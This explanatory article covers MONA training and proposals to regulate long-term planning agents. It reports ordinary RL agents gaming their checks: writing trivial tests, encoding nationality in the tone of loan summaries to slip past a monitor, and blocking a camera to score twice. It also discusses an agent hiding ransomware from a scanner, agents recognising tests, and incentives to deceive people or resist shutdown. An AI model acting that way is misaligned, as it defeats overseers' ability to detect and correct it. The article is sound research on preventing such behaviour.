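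Ignoring results wastes useful information when the measure of success is reliable. A truck that crashes in the simulator has failed, so its designers had good reason to learn from crashes. But in the sales-target example, the agent can distort the measure. A terminal value learned from past results would be 1.0 for the lower target and 0.8 for the higher one, so the agent would again choose the lower target.

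Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in the blog post *MONA* that foresight is easier to control when it comes from an overseer than when it comes from optimising later rewards. They reason that when an overseer supplies the foresight, training encourages only strategies that made sense to a person beforehand.

### Three test environments

The researchers built three environments in which multi-step hacking was possible and easy to observe. They gave the ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards, so the only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

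In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. This rating counted for only a tenth as much as the score for passing the tests, so an ordinary agent lost little reward by writing poor tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on a separate set of good tests.

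The second environment simulated loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers created the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

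The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored well above that, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise because they had hidden the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 with expenses of $61,113, one summary called the job stable and the finances sound. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary warned that the applicant had very little money to spare and suggested checking their work history. Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores and left the MONA agents' scores about the same.

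This experiment is better evidence for short-sighted training than for approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for 1 point each. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can score twice by blocking the camera first. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent learned to push in one box. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

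Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training looked. A longer horizon made the agent more likely to finish the task but also more likely to cheat. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though some settings still gave good results without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, longer horizons remained safe. The designer of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest way to cheat takes and would have to guess cautiously.

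The approval in this environment was unusually good, because the researchers calculated it from an agent that already did the task as intended. They also built all three environments to make cheating possible. In a fourth environment, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders tried several ways of sharing information but went back to competing, so the researchers could not test whether MONA helps there. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training setup.

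### How much the approval may depend on results

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways an overseer can produce approval, from safest to least safe. In the table's examples, an agent proposes a supplier for the coming year.

| How the overseer scores the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | The buyer asks whether the supplier fits their own plan for the year |
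| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | The buyer asks whether the supplier would help the agent keep the shelves full |
| Delegates the prediction to a better forecaster | A research team or prediction market forecasts the result |
| Finishes the task themselves, usually in a simulator | The buyer runs a simulated year with the supplier |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent runs the simulated year |
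| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The company waits for the year's profit |

The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect the second method to be the best choice in many cases and used it in their main language model experiments.

They also showed how training can go wrong further down the list. In the loan environment, they gave each summary to a second, fixed model and used the score for its decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to the profitable answer, so nationality affected the decisions again, even though the training was short-sighted.

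Delegating to better forecasters has a similar weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden clue and correctly forecast a high score for the agent. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders expected it to do well.

### When the overseer cannot see why an action is good

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues use this move, known as Move 37, to explain the main drawback of their method. A human overseer would probably have given the move a low score, so an agent trained on approval would have had little chance of learning it.

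In a simpler example from the Beer Game, when demand doubled, the firm that ordered 24 cases at once did better than the one that ordered 12. An overseer who forgot the delivery delay might mistake the larger order for panic and prefer the smaller one. MONA would then teach the agent to order 12, even though training on later costs would favour 24.

An agent can explain its reasons before the overseer scores the action, which may keep the overseer from rejecting some good but surprising ideas. Explaining also gives the agent an opportunity to be persuasive instead of correct.

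An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer can accurately predict how well they would do from any position but is not good at choosing the next move. An agent that uses those predictions to compare every possible move will do at least as well as the overseer, and may do better. Farquhar and colleagues prove this and call it a one-step improvement on the expert. Ordinary training can take an agent much further from what the overseer would do, with better or worse results.

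Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct. They recommend it when a company cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them. Training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor can make matters worse, since the agent may learn to avoid detection. In their example, an agent told to make money discovers that it can email ransomware. If a scanner blocks the malicious code and the developers train the agent against that scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

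### Criticism and a partial reproduction

Filan (2025), who interviewed Lindner for the podcast AXRP, doubted that the programming experiment supports the general argument. If the rater had checked only whether the tests were correct, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer ten good tests to ten copies of a trivial one. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured more thorough tests without being told to, as a person would. The researchers had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone.

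The same rater scored the ordinary agents' tests, and those agents still learned to cheat, so the rater's preference cannot be the whole explanation. But that preference does mean that MONA depends on the overseer finding the first step of a bad plan at least slightly worse than the alternative.

Filan also raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer who approves an action is imagining the future it leads to and can imagine it wrongly. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the opening of a book, and the overseer approves because the finished book seems likely to sell, without realising that it will be propaganda. The training would then reward the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method doesn't rule this out, but argue that such plans are much less likely when the agent isn't trained to search for them.

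A reader of the blog post asked whether agents would learn to impress the overseer without getting anything done. Shah answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would help prevent simple mistakes. His answer is more convincing for a restaurant booking, where the next screen shows the mistake, than for a yearly supply contract.

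Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when the approval is imperfect. He confirmed the original comparison using results the DeepMind team had released, without repeating the full training. He then trained a simple classifier to supply the approval by predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with learned approval |
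|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The last column shows the best of Heath's runs with learned approval. The agent never cheated, but in about 88% of cases it didn't do the task either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. He trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

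His classifier also learned from examples of cheating. MONA is meant for situations where the overseer cannot recognise cheating, and such an overseer would have no examples to give the classifier.

### The argument against building long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon (definition given by Kraus in an interview with Cohen for the Center for AI Policy's podcast).

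The argument begins with an agent trained to maximise its reward over a long period. People can withhold that reward, for example by switching the agent off. The agent would expect more reward if it could prevent this, so a sufficiently capable one has an incentive to deceive people or take control away from them. An agent that can earn reward only until the end of today has much less to gain from preventing a shutdown next month.

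Cohen told Kraus that an earlier, more technical version of the argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must also consider that controlling the source of its reward might count as success, and be able to test this without giving up much. A takeover must also be possible. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject the conclusion, but Cohen complained that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without saying which step is wrong.

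Testing may not reveal the danger. An agent given a real opportunity to escape control might succeed, but a capable agent may recognise a fake opportunity as a test and behave well until its release. Claude Fable 5.2 has already recognised a much more ordinary test, the simulated vending machine, and became more cautious as a result. Cohen expects fake tests to work on each new generation of agents until one recognises them, so years of good results would be little evidence of how that one would behave.

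Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to control the resources needed to build such agents, and to require reporting. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers know how to make these agents safe, and would exempt systems that only imitate people.

He has also proposed a short-sighted design in which the agent works in a sealed room with one person and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. Anything it does to the outside world happens too late to affect that reward. The agent's horizon is a single session, rather than the single step used in MONA, and the design relies on the room's walls to keep the agent's effects inside.

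### Competitive cost

Cohen conceded that his sealed agent would be inconvenient for some businesses because it could not interact quickly with the economy. A company using one to order stock would have to wait for each session to end before sending orders. Kraus thought businesses would build agents without such limits by default.

MONA has a milder version of the same problem. Its agents usually score lower on whatever the company measures, so a company that trusts its measure will prefer ordinary training. When a reader of the blog post asked why AI companies were not already using the method, Shah declined to speculate about them but said there was not yet much serious reward hacking to prevent.

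A ban would remove this disadvantage only if it covered every competitor. For other countries, Cohen suggested treaties or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware.

### Useful long tasks

A ban could also prevent useful work. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests agents by having them run a simulated startup for a year, because running a business often means accepting a worse result now for a better one later. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* argues that agents could bring large benefits if people can make them safe, and looks for practices to prevent harm at each stage of building and using them.

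This is a stronger objection to a ban than to MONA. Under MONA, an overseer who understands why a startup should lose money in its first year can approve the spending, and the agent will learn to spend the money.

It may be hard to make AI good at long-term planning without also making it more dangerous. A forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that an agent able to finish long projects will almost by definition behave as if it wants to finish them. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies how to improve long-term planning in language-model agents, warns that better planning may also help agents exploit weaknesses in the systems that score them.

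### Which agents a ban would cover

Cohen and colleagues use a broad definition. Software that plans a factory's batches for the next 20 weeks prefers some plans to others because they serve a long-term goal, but nobody fears that it will escape. The definition therefore relies mostly on the words "sufficiently capable" to separate dangerous agents from harmless ones.

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report that Kolt also co-wrote, found no agreed definition even of an AI agent. It describes agents by characteristics that systems can have to different degrees, so regulators have no obvious cutoff to use.

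Cohen suggested using training computation as a rough guide to capability. He was unsure what the limit should be, mentioning ten to the power of "20 something" operations and then "maybe 10 to the 30 something". He accepted that any limit would also stop some harmless systems.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) agrees that capable long-term planners are dangerous but thinks training computation is the wrong measure. Much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation during use, so a model below the limit could become dangerous later. Measuring computation during use is also difficult, because agents can share results or save them for another task.

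Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. For example, if experience shows that sequences of 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100. The number of actions is easier to observe than intelligence, but it depends on what counts as one action, just as an autonomy score changes when an agent splits its tasks. It also doesn't determine risk, since a hundred weekly milk orders are less risky than signing one large contract. Osogami assumes that developers have already removed any single action that would be harmful in normal circumstances, but this is hard to do for an agent that is allowed to spend money.

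An agent trained with MONA would be a difficult case for any of these rules. It could carry out a year-long plan, one approved step at a time, without having been trained on the plan's results. It would act like a long-term planner, but its training would give it much less reason to resist being switched off. A regulator could inspect the training records to see how it was trained, but they would not be conclusive. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may have goals that differ from its reward, and could use a single step to commit itself to pursuing them later.
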